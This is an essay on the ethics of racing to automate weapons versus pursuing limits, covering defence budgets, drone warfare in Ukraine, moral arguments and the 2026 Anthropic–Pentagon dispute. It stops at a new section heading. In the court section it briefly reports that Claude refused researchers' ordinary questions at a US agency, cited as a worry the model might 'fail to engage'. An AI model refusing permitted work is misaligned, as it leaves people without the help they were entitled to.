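# Racing to automate weapons or agreeing to limit them: the ethics of the choice

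## The two courses and where the contest stands

Several states are building weapons that, once switched on, can find and attack targets with little or no human involvement. They are also spending heavily on related technology, from remotely piloted drones to software that proposes targets. Some officials and strategists argue that a responsible state ought to take and keep the lead, because otherwise a less scrupulous rival will. Critics answer that such a competition makes everyone less safe, and that governments should work toward binding limits instead.

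The ethical question is whether a state can defend leading a race to automate weapons when it could work for limits. Much of the answer depends on what the weapons do and how much states have actually committed to them, and public discussion is often imprecise about both.

### Terms

An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The US Defense Department uses nearly the same definition in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, as does the International Committee of the Red Cross. The Red Cross adds that the person who uses such a weapon does not choose the particular target or know exactly when and where the strike will come. Someone specifies what counts as a target, such as a type of radar signal or the shape of a tank, and sensors and software detect matches. A human still makes a decision,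 but it applies to a class of things in some area over some period, rather than to a particular vehicle at a particular moment, as an ordinary decision to fire does.

*Automated military systems* include autonomous weapons and software that proposes targets, plans operations or helps command forces. *Human control* means that people have enough understanding of a weapon's use, and enough power over it, for a person to decide on the attack and be held responsible for it.

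An *arms race* is competitive arming in which each side builds weapons mainly because the other does. Two states can both spend heavily on the same weapon without racing if each has its own reasons for building it.

*Global governance* means the treaties, institutions and habits through which states handle problems that none of them can settle alone, with no world government to enforce the result. The main forum for autonomous weapons has been the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members have discussed them since 2014. The members agreed in November 2026 to spend two more years on a possible accord, without committing to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*.

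*Human security* is security measured by people's safety and welfare, whereas the older idea of security is based on the power or territory of states. The United Nations Development Programme brought the phrase into wide use in 1994. The two measures can give different results, since a government may strengthen its position against a rival while leaving people, its own or another country's, in more danger than before.

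### Four policies

People in this debate often confuse four policies a state might adopt. *Leading* is seeking a lasting advantage over every rival. *Matching* is arming only enough that a rival would gain nothing by attacking. *Reciprocal restraint* is limiting one's own weapons on condition that rivals limit theirs. *Unilateral restraint* is limiting them whatever rivals do.

Suppose a state learns that its neighbour has bought 10,000 attack drones. It could try to match the neighbour by buying interceptors, hardening its airfields and holding enough drones of its own that invading it would do the neighbour more harm than good. It would not need more drones than the neighbour to do this. It could instead try to lead, which requires having more or better drones and keeping that advantage after the neighbour responds. Both states can match successfully at the same time, but if both try to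 lead, at least one will fail.

Some familiar arguments prove little once the policies are kept apart. "China will build these weapons whatever we do" is, if true, a good reason against unilateral restraint. It is not yet a reason to lead, since matching China might meet the same danger. It is also not a reason against reciprocal restraint, unless China would refuse a deal or cheat on it. Critics of the race can make the opposite mistake by treating the case against leading as a case for disarming alone.

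Some of the policies can also be combined. A government can match its rivals now while offering to stop if they will. NATO did this in 1979, when it announced new missiles for Europe and, in the same decision, offered Moscow talks on limiting them.

A government cannot easily prove to outsiders whether its policy is to match its rivals or to lead them. A warehouse full of drones looks the same under either policy, so rivals have to judge by numbers and by what leaders say. American leaders have been fairly clear that they aim to lead. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told troops that the country should aim for "technological and military dominance on the battlefield for decades to come", as Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*.

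### From remote control to target selection

The first-person-view (FPV) drone is at the low end of the scale. It is a small aircraft that a pilot steers into a target by live video. Russia and Ukraine use these drones in enormous numbers. Their weak point is the radio link. If the enemy jams it, the pilot loses control of the drone, often in the last seconds before impact.

Terminal guidance deals with that problem. The pilot marks an object on the screen, and software steers the drone to it over the last stretch, even if the link fails. Because a person picked the target, such a drone is not an autonomous weapon under the definition above. The American Javelin anti-tank missile has worked in much the same way since the 1990s.

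Loitering munitions circle over an area until a target turns up, then dive on it. Because the name refers only to how they fly, it causes a lot of confusion about who chooses the target. With the American Switchblade or the Russian Lancet, an operator normally watches the video and picks the target. The Israeli Harpy, on sale since the 1990s, homes in on radar emissions and dives at the source without an operator approving the particular radar.

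Weapons that select their own targets have existed for decades. In automatic mode, ship-defence guns such as the American Phalanx detect and shoot at incoming missiles faster than a crew could react. These older systems work from narrow target descriptions, such as an active radar or a fast object closing on a ship, and mostly in places where few civilians or civilian objects would match them. Cheap cameras and trained image-recognition models now make it feasible to use descriptions like "truck" or "person" on inexpensive aircraft flying over roads and villages.

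### What is in use, and what people only allege

The evidence for terminal guidance is good. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent, and that people still made the decision to strike. These figures deserve some caution because they come largely from the people who make and fly the drones. There is real demand for the technology, though. In July 2025 Auterion, an American-German software company, announced that it would send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract.

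Claims of greater autonomy have less evidence behind them. Ukraine's military intelligence service said in June 2025 that a Russian drone it calls the V2U can search for and select targets by itself, and it published details of the Nvidia computer inside. The computer is decent evidence of what the drone might be able to do, but it doesn't show whether a Russian operator had approved the target on any given flight, and the claim comes from a party to the war. Ukrainian firms have made comparable claims about their own products. In 2023 the company behind the Saker Scout drone, which has a commercial interest in promoting it, told *New Scientist* that the aircraft had carried out attacks without human oversight on a small scale.

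The best-known case outside Ukraine, in Libya, has the same gap. A United Nations panel of experts wrote in 2021 that forces there had used weapons, including the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, that could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that any of these weapons had selected and struck a person in that mode.

According to the Los Angeles Times, activists at the November 2026 talks said that drones able to strike independently had already seen some use in conflict zones but had not been widely deployed. That seems about right. In 2025 and 2026, Ukraine and Russia have let software fly drones the last leg to a target that a human chose, and they have done so at scale. Software has probably also selected targets entirely on its own over a cluttered land battlefield, but no public evidence proves a particular case.

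### The American programme

In April 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress for up to $54.6 billion for fiscal year 2027 to fund the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a Pentagon office that tests uncrewed systems and works on integrating them. The group had received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026, and DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) put the increase at more than 24,000 per cent.

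The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison is misleading because DAWG was a new and small office in 2026, and most of the Pentagon's drone money was elsewhere in the budget. The department had sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems that year, according to DefenseScoop. The $53.6 billion that officials cite for the new programme is a fourfold rise from that figure, which is still very large. The remaining $1 billion of the $54.6 billion appears to be the part in the regular budget.

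Nor would all the money buy autonomous weapons. A Pentagon official told the military news site Task & Purpose that the request covered "all unmanned efforts", training and upkeep included, and that the group would have up to five years to spend it. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, gives the breakdown:

| Purpose | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | 16.9 |
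| Countering other forces' uncrewed systems | 14.4 |
| Contested logistics (supplying forces under threat) | 13.5 |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 |
| Institutional systems and personnel | 4.3 |

The budget line closest to this subject is collaborative autonomy, at $4.5 billion, or about 8 per cent of the total. Some of the purchased drones will also have autonomous functions, so that figure is better treated as a minimum. It is still about twenty times DAWG's whole budget for the year before.

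Congress has so far not agreed to most of this. As Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) explains, only $1 billion of the request was in the standard defence budget. The rest depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending by a simple majority. (Oliverio treats the roughly $50 billion in reconciliation money that Hegseth asked for in October as a separate sum. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* lists the $53.6 billion inside the reconciliation request, so the two are probably the same money.)

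In June the House Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) set aside $1 billion for the group. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* later proposed an additional $3 billion, spread across the military services. Even if this comes on top of the House's $1 billion, the total would be about 7 per cent of what the Pentagon wanted. Neither bill had become law by early December, and lawmakers faced a shutdown deadline on 11 December, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Appropriators’ $1.07 Trillion Defense Bill Shifts $69 Billion From Reconciliation Request*. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’* reports that Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion reconciliation bill meant to fund the rest "is not going to happen". He thought a version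 with around $100 billion for defence might have a better chance.

The appropriators' published complaints are about the method of payment and don't amount to restraint. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the senators object that one-time money unsettles long-term planning, and that the Pentagon had committed only half of the previous reconciliation funds almost a year after Congress passed them. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies. Its draft would also write safeguards into law, such as a way for operators to intervene and records of how a system selected its targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the Pentagon would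 consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to protect the cheap autonomous ones if the reconciliation money never comes, according to Smith's *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (2026). None of these positions depends on what China or Russia does, as reciprocal restraint would.

The new military command has also been announced but is not yet secure. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth unveiled an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, with some of the powers of a separate military service. The target date is 1 October 2027, but creating the command in full requires legislation. A Pentagon memo of 30 November repeats that date for an initial capability and sets a deadline of 7 January for naming a commander. Under the memo, the secretary can delegate authorities he already has if Congress does not legislate, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon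 memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The start-up money was to come from the same doubtful reconciliation bill, according to Myers (2026) in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* also questions whether the command has enough support in the annual defence policy bill. However, the Senate Armed Services draft would require a robotics and autonomous systems command, so some version of the idea has support in Congress.

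### China and Russia

China publishes no comparable figure for autonomous weapons. Its official defence budget rose 7.2 per cent in 2025, to about 1.78 trillion yuan (roughly $250 billion), and most outside estimates of its real spending are higher. The government's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon, and the military parade of September 2025 included uncrewed aircraft, ground robots and large underwater vehicles. The parade is weak evidence of autonomy, though, because spectators cannot tell how much of a vehicle's behaviour a human controls.

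Procurement records are better evidence, though older. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a Georgetown University study by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy, used contracts from 2020 to estimate that the Chinese military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly comparable with American spending at the time. The estimate includes all kinds of AI, even for logistics and maintenance, and is a poor guide to spending in 2026. Since the 1990s, when it bought the Harpy from Israel, China has also had at least one weapon that selects targets entirely on its own.

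Russia is arming for its current war in Ukraine. President Putin said in April 2025 that Russian forces had received more than 1.5 million drones in the previous year. Most were presumably first-person-view (FPV) drones flown by human pilots. In November 2025 Russia announced that it had formed a separate branch for uncrewed systems, almost two years after Ukraine ordered the creation of its own.

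### Whether this is an arms race

Heather Roff, a political theorist who works on military technology, questioned the label "arms race" in *The frame problem* (2019). She argued that artificial intelligence is a collection of techniques with mostly civilian uses, so governments cannot count and compare it as they do warheads. She also thought the label could do harm, since states that believe they are in a race behave accordingly.

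In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, argued that military AI did not meet the usual academic definition of an arms race. Under that definition, rivals push up each other's military spending at abnormal rates, but one estimate put American spending on military AI at about $5 billion, under 1 per cent of the defence budget. Scharre still thought states faced a *security dilemma*, in which what one state does to be safe makes another less safe, and the other responds in kind. He warned that fear of falling behind could push militaries to field systems before testing them properly.

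The spending part of Scharre's argument is out of date, since a fourfold increase in one year is abnormal growth, even if it is only a request. The causal part holds up better, because it isn't obvious that the Pentagon is asking for the money mainly because of China. Replicator, the drone programme that DAWG absorbed, began in 2023 as a counter to China, according to Defense One. By 2026 officials were pointing to Ukraine. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, briefing reporters on the budget, cited Ukraine's ability to fight drones with drones cheaply and in large numbers, and Hegseth presented the new command as a lesson of the same war. An army that has watched other countries' wars would probably want many of these drones even if China had none. It is harder still to tell from public documents how far China's programme is a response to the American one.

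Russia and Ukraine are the clearer case of action and reaction. When one side jams radio links, the other turns to fibre-optic cable or terminal guidance, and soon both sides have the jammers and the countermeasures. Some definitions of an arms race would still exclude this competition because it is happening during a war. The political scientist Samuel Huntington, in *Arms Races* (1958), reserved the term for competition in peacetime.

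Whether this is an arms race matters because a common excuse for arming and a common remedy both depend on the answer. "We build because they build" excuses a state only if it is true. If the United States would buy the same weapons anyway, it needs a justification that doesn't mention China, and a Chinese offer to stop would change little. If each state is responding to the other, reciprocal restraint could work, but a state that sets out to lead also bears part of the responsibility for what its rivals build in reply. On the present evidence, "security dilemma" describes the American and Chinese programmes better than "arms race" does. Roff argues that this could change, and a defence secretary who promises decades of dominance gives Beijing a reason to race.

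## The moral case for staying ahead

People who defend staying ahead make five main arguments. These often appear in the same speech, but they don't all support the same policy. Some would justify buying drones but give no reason to have better ones than everyone else.

### Protecting citizens, and the case of Ukraine

The most familiar argument starts from a government's duty to protect the people who live under it. The best protection is to prevent an attack, and a rival is less likely to attack a country whose forces would defeat it. Automated forces can be larger and faster than forces that need a trained person for every aircraft or gun, so a government that could build them but declines to risks other people's lives.

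Ukraine is the hardest case for critics of these weapons. Russia, with more than three times Ukraine's population, invaded in February 2022. Article 51 of the United Nations Charter recognises a state's right to defend itself against armed attack, and few lawyers outside Russia doubt that it covers Ukraine. The country is also short of soldiers. In April 2024 it lowered the minimum age for conscription from 27 to 25, and it has been reluctant to go lower. Drones do much of what it lacks the infantry and shells to do, and guidance software lets them complete attacks that jamming would otherwise stop. Anyone who wants to ban that software has to explain where Ukraine would find the soldiers to replace it.

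Critics would do better to concede this and dispute how much follows from it. Ukraine's main aim is to ensure that Russia gains nothing by attacking, which calls for matching Russia's overall strength. A country with fewer soldiers needs better machines, or more of them, to compensate, so a lead in one weapon can be part of matching Russia. Ukraine also wants its occupied land back, and for that it needs superiority, at least where it attacks. This is the closest the case comes to supporting a lead. But Ukraine would need that superiority only until it recovered the land or made peace, so Hegseth's "decades" of dominance need some other justification.

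The case is also weaker for full autonomy than for terminal guidance, which leaves the choice of target to a person. Software that also picks targets would help Ukraine where jamming cuts the video before the pilot has found a target, or where the army has more drones than pilots. Whether these military needs justify giving up human choice of targets probably depends on the place, since a tree line between two armies has far fewer civilians than a road out of a besieged town.

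Unlike Ukraine, the United States isn't being invaded. American officials can reply that they were able to arm Ukraine only because they had factories and stocks, and that Taiwan might need the same help. That is a good argument for capacity, but again not for a lasting lead. The best objection to the argument from protection is that a duty to protect people requires doing what makes them safer, and military superiority may not. A rival who sees a lead opening up may arm faster, or attack before it grows. Ukraine's experience is little help in judging this risk, because the country was already at war.

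### Sparing soldiers

Bradley Strawser, a philosopher who taught at the US Naval Postgraduate School, argued in *Moral Predators* (2010) that armed forces have a duty to use uninhabited aircraft. He gives the example of bomb disposal, where an officer does wrong by sending a person to defuse a roadside bomb if a robot could do it as well. Strawser generalised this into his principle of unnecessary risk, which holds that someone who orders another person to achieve a good goal must not expose that person to lethal danger unless the danger helps to achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. Flying over enemy territory puts a pilot in lethal danger, so if an aircraft flown from the ground would do the job as well, the air force ought to use it, and anyone who wants the pilot on board has to justify that choice.

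1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) quotes Strawser's description of drones as extending "a long historical trajectory of removing a warrior ever farther from his foe".

The principle applies only when the goal is good, so it gives an army fighting a war of conquest no duty to keep its soldiers out of danger. The Brooklyn Rail (2016) objected that this duty is less compelling when the soldiers' objective is unjust. Strawser had already restricted his claim to just military action, so the objection limits who can use the argument but leaves the argument intact. He also required that the safer means be about as capable and that it not make the world worse in other ways.

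The principle supports autonomy less clearly than it supports remote control. A pilot who flies a drone over Yemen from a base in Nevada is in almost no physical danger. Letting software choose the targets would not make that pilot safer, so the principle gives no reason to do it. In Ukraine, though, drone pilots often work within a few kilometres of the front, and Russian forces hunt them. Autonomy would save some of their lives if it let them work from further back or let one pilot do the job of five.

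In *The Moral Case for the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), the philosopher Erich Riesen argued that autonomous weapons would protect soldiers from psychological and moral risk as well as from death. Remote pilots may be physically safe, but they watch the people they kill, sometimes for days beforehand, and some of them suffer for it. The argument has some merit, but part of what Riesen counts as a risk looks like an appropriate response to killing someone, and a military might kill more if killing troubled its soldiers less. Somebody also has to order the weapon's use, and that person could carry the same burden.

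Strawser himself did not extend his argument to autonomous weapons. In a 2015 paper with Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins, he argued that they would be objectionable even if they behaved as well as people, because a machine can't act for the right reasons. Simpson and Müller (2015) disagreed in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, holding that such weapons are permissible if they redistribute risk fairly, and that some would. Their condition points to the most serious objection, that the weapons may shift danger from soldiers to civilians instead of removing it.

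Even if that objection fails, the argument is about protecting soldiers and has little to do with being ahead. A bomb-disposal robot spares the technician whether or not the enemy has a better robot. The exception is equipment that defends soldiers against enemy drones. Falling behind there does get people killed, but keeping up would be enough.

### Whether machines would obey the law better

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known version of this argument in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). People in combat break the laws of war out of fear, anger, exhaustion or a wish to avenge their friends. Robots don't feel any of these. A robot also doesn't have to shoot first to save itself, so it can wait until the situation is clearer. Arkin thought that robots could eventually do better than soldiers in some narrow situations,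 which would save civilians, but he didn't claim that they would be perfect.

One of Arkin's examples is the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer recorded the airliner climbing, while sailors under great stress reported that it was descending towards them. Arkin also cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006. About a tenth of the soldiers and marines admitted to mistreating civilians or damaging property unnecessarily. Only 55 per cent of the soldiers and 40 per cent of the marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian.

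This is decent evidence for half of the empirical premise, that people often behave badly. There is only thin evidence for the other half, that machines would behave better. Arkin and his colleagues built an "ethical governor", a program that checks a proposed attack against a set of rules and blocks it if it breaks one. They demonstrated it in simulation, where the program can be given the facts, such as that the place is a cemetery. On a battlefield, the weapon would have to determine for itself whether a man is carrying a rifle or a rake, and whether he is trying to surrender.

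Riesen doesn't supply the missing evidence either. He argues for weapons that can reliably follow the laws of war, so he assumes that somebody has solved the problem. He adds that machines could use non-lethal force where soldiers would have to kill to protect themselves. The idea is plausible, since a Ukrainian brigade claimed in July 2025 to have taken prisoners using only drones and ground robots. But people were controlling those machines, and most drones that armies buy in bulk are small flying bombs.

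Nobody has published a field trial comparing how often autonomous weapons and soldiers attack the wrong people. The limited public evidence suggests that machines can fail in ways people would not. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Scharre describes a test in which eight US marines tried to approach a sensor system undetected. Engineers had trained the system to detect people, using data from marines who were walking. All eight marines succeeded. Two somersaulted across the ground, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree.

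Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the supplier of the AI model Claude, has given similar evidence about a different technology. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". A company has little commercial reason to understate what its product can do. But his remark applies to large general-purpose models, and a narrow image-recognition program that looks for tanks in open country may be much more reliable at that one task.

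Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, said in January 2021 that there was a "moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis" that autonomous weapons would make fewer mistakes. Because the claim is still a hypothesis, it supports research and testing rather than use. Arkin himself favoured a moratorium on use until the machines could meet the standard.

The best objection to this comparison is that a military doesn't have to choose between a frightened soldier and a machine acting alone, because it can give the soldier the machine's help. The computer on the *Vincennes* had the right altitude but the crew misread it, and the remedy for that is a better display or software that warns the crew of the mistake. Some crimes also come from orders rather than panic, and a weapon that follows instructions perfectly has nobody aboard who might intervene, as Hugh Thompson, an American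 helicopter pilot, did at My Lai in 1968. He landed between US troops and the Vietnamese villagers they were killing, and got some of the villagers out.

If automated weapons turned out to spare civilians, it would be good for every country to have them, which is an odd conclusion to draw from an argument for staying ahead. Americans ought to want Russia to have them too, and keeping the technology from rivals would lead to more civilian deaths.

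### Who ought to hold the lead

If some state is going to have the best automated forces, the argument goes, it should be one with independent courts, a free press, an elected legislature and military lawyers, because such a state is less likely to use them for conquest or against its own people. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, set up by Congress in 2018 and led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, took roughly this view in its *Final Report* (2021). The commissioners saw the contest with China as one of values as well as technology, and wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. They opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because they expected Russia and China to break any promise they made. Their one firm limit was that only humans should authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

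Amodei agrees with much of this, despite his quarrel with the Pentagon. He told CBS News, "I believe we have to defend our country from autocratic adversaries" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

The argument holds only if some states have better laws than others and those laws keep working while those states race. The commissioners attached a similar condition when they judged that autonomous weapons could comply with the laws of war, provided that a human commander or operator authorised their use and the military had designed and tested them properly.

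Five years later, the official emphasis was on speed. The 9 January AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". Hegseth, who signed the document, writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but he estimates neither risk. By alignment he presumably means how well an AI system does what its users intend. He tells officials to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war", and he wants them to have the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute.

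Hegseth also orders the removal of "blockers" to a list of things that includes "test and evaluation and certification". This could mean that nothing should hold up testing, or that testing holds up everything else. He probably meant that testing is one of the obstacles, since the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". If so, he was proposing to loosen the condition the commission had relied on.

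The strategy covers all military AI, including office software, so not all of this haste is about weapons. But one of its seven lead projects would use AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Directive 3000.09 is a department policy, not a statute, and it is unclear whether the new board could waive parts of it. If the safeguards that the Senate Armed Services Committee wants became law, the board could not waive them.

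Other restraints are under strain too. In February 2025 Hegseth removed the senior uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and said that military lawyers should not be roadblocks. Automation could also weaken an older restraint, a government's need for many people's cooperation before it can use force. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that this was Amodei's main worry about autonomous weapons in a January 2026 essay, in which he feared there would be too few "fingers on the button".

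Defenders of staying ahead can correctly answer that American restraints are still stronger than Chinese or Russian ones. Some state may well come out ahead, and most people in democracies would prefer that it be a democracy. But the argument weakens each time the leader drops a restraint to stay ahead. It also assumes that a lead in this technology lasts long enough to be useful. In Ukraine, where the parts are cheap and wreckage falls on the other side's territory, the two armies have often copied each other's inventions within months.

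### "If we don't, others will"

Jonathan Glover, a British philosopher, examined this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). People who use it sometimes mean that their own contribution is too small to matter. Glover answered with a story about a hundred villagers, who each have a hundred beans for lunch, and a hundred hungry bandits. If each bandit takes one villager's whole lunch, each has done harm. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager, no villager can notice the loss of a single bean, but they all still go hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for his share of the harm even though nobody could feel it. By the same reasoning, an engineer who writes a small part of a targeting program can't count her share as zero.

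People can also mean that somebody else would do the same job if they refused. Bernard Williams, another British philosopher, gave a famous example in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, hears of a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. If he turns it down, a keener man will take it and push the research harder. Williams thought that George could still have good reason to refuse, because what a person does with his own life has a special importance for him. Glover was less sympathetic to refusing just to avoid personal involvement, since he thought it helps nobody if the result really would be the same. But he doubted that this is true as often as people claim. The replacement may be slower or worse at the job, and one person's refusal may encourage others to refuse.

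This gives a practical test for any refusal: who took over the work, and what else changed?

### Anthropic's refusal

The 2026 quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon is a rare chance to apply that test, because the lawsuits put both parties' documents on record. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

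That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions and kept those two. Hegseth's January strategy then made "any lawful use" a standard term in all the department's AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. That law lets the government compel companies to meet national needs.

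Amodei refused on 26 February, for narrower reasons than the publicity suggested. He had no objection in principle to fully autonomous weapons, which he wrote "may prove critical for our national defense", but he argued that the technology wasn't ready and that proper safeguards did not exist. He offered to help the Pentagon make the weapons more reliable, and he accepted that the government, not a company, makes military decisions. He did object in principle to mass surveillance at home.

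Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave its reasons in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He argued that Anthropic wanted to restrict the military more than the law did, and that it had asked for an "approval role" in operations. He later explained that in December Anthropic's leaders had said officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Michael also complained that someone at Anthropic had questioned Claude's use in an operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) uses press reports that Anthropic put on the record to identify the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

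The Pentagon has a serious point, since voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Thayer (2026) argues similarly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company is free to decline the government's business, but that a supplier of critical technology causes real uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but a much weaker reason to punish the first one, which is what the lawsuits were mainly about.

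On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company. The formal decision came on 3 March and relied on two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. The company therefore had to sue in two courts, which reached opposite results.

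| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose conduct creates a "risk" | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| View of the motive | Unlawful retaliation for public criticism | Response to the refusal of a contract term |
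| Position in late November | Permanent injunction | Anthropic's request for a rehearing pending |

The judges also differed on what Anthropic could do to the Pentagon's systems. Lin found it undisputed that the company could not access, change or switch off a model once the military had installed it. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, looked at the earlier stage, when Anthropic trains the model. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his view that the department could reasonably worry that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that his evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. According to Lin, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and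 Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Katsas wrote that he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions".

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request.

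### Whether the refusal made a difference

Hegseth evidently thought Anthropic was replaceable. He told its representatives on 24 February that he had "many other vendors" who had never raised such concerns. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) noted in January that the Pentagon was planning to put Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, on its classified and unclassified networks. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

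It is less clear how far OpenAI replaced Anthropic on the disputed uses. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and included a principle of human responsibility for the use of force. Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that later leaked. Both men had an interest in having their own version believed. No public evidence shows whether OpenAI's models now do anything that Anthropic refused to let Claude do.

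The Pentagon's conduct suggests that replacing Claude was at least inconvenient. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to provide its services on the grounds that they were essential, and Trump allowed up to six months for the changeover. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about a new contract, "I think we are very close here." By April officials were discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's newer model. This doesn't show that the refusal stopped a weapon, but it does suggest that "somebody else will do it" was not the whole truth, since the Pentagon would not have needed to threaten Anthropic if it had a perfect substitute.

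Anthropic's refusal had side effects, in Glover's sense, in both directions. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, and retired senior officers filed another. The refusal also made public a contract term that few people outside the industry would otherwise have noticed. But other companies have now seen what refusing can cost. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they took full effect, could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, although the government pointed out that the company's valuation had since risen. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, wrote that a contractor must now "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". If her colleagues' ruling stands, it will probably discourage more companies from refusing than Anthropic's example encourages to do so.

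The excuse that others will build the weapons anyway works less well for states than for companies. When OpenAI supplies the Pentagon in Anthropic's place, the Pentagon still gets a similar service, but a Chinese drone doesn't replace an American one. If China builds 100,000 autonomous drones and the United States builds as many, the world has 200,000 instead of 100,000. An American government therefore can't claim that its restraint would change nothing. Officials usually mean that restraint would leave the country exposed or leave the wrong state in front. These are the earlier arguments from protection and legal restraint, and the same objections apply. How many weapons China builds may also depend on the United States, because Chinese planners can watch what it builds before they decide.

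## Why an arms race can leave every side less safe

If China responds to what the United States builds, the United States can spend heavily on weapons and end up in more danger than before. The best-known version of this argument came from Herbert York, whose *Race to oblivion* (1970) gave it its name. York had worked on the Manhattan Project, been the first director of the Livermore hydrogen bomb laboratory, and overseen research and engineering at the Pentagon.

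### More power, less security

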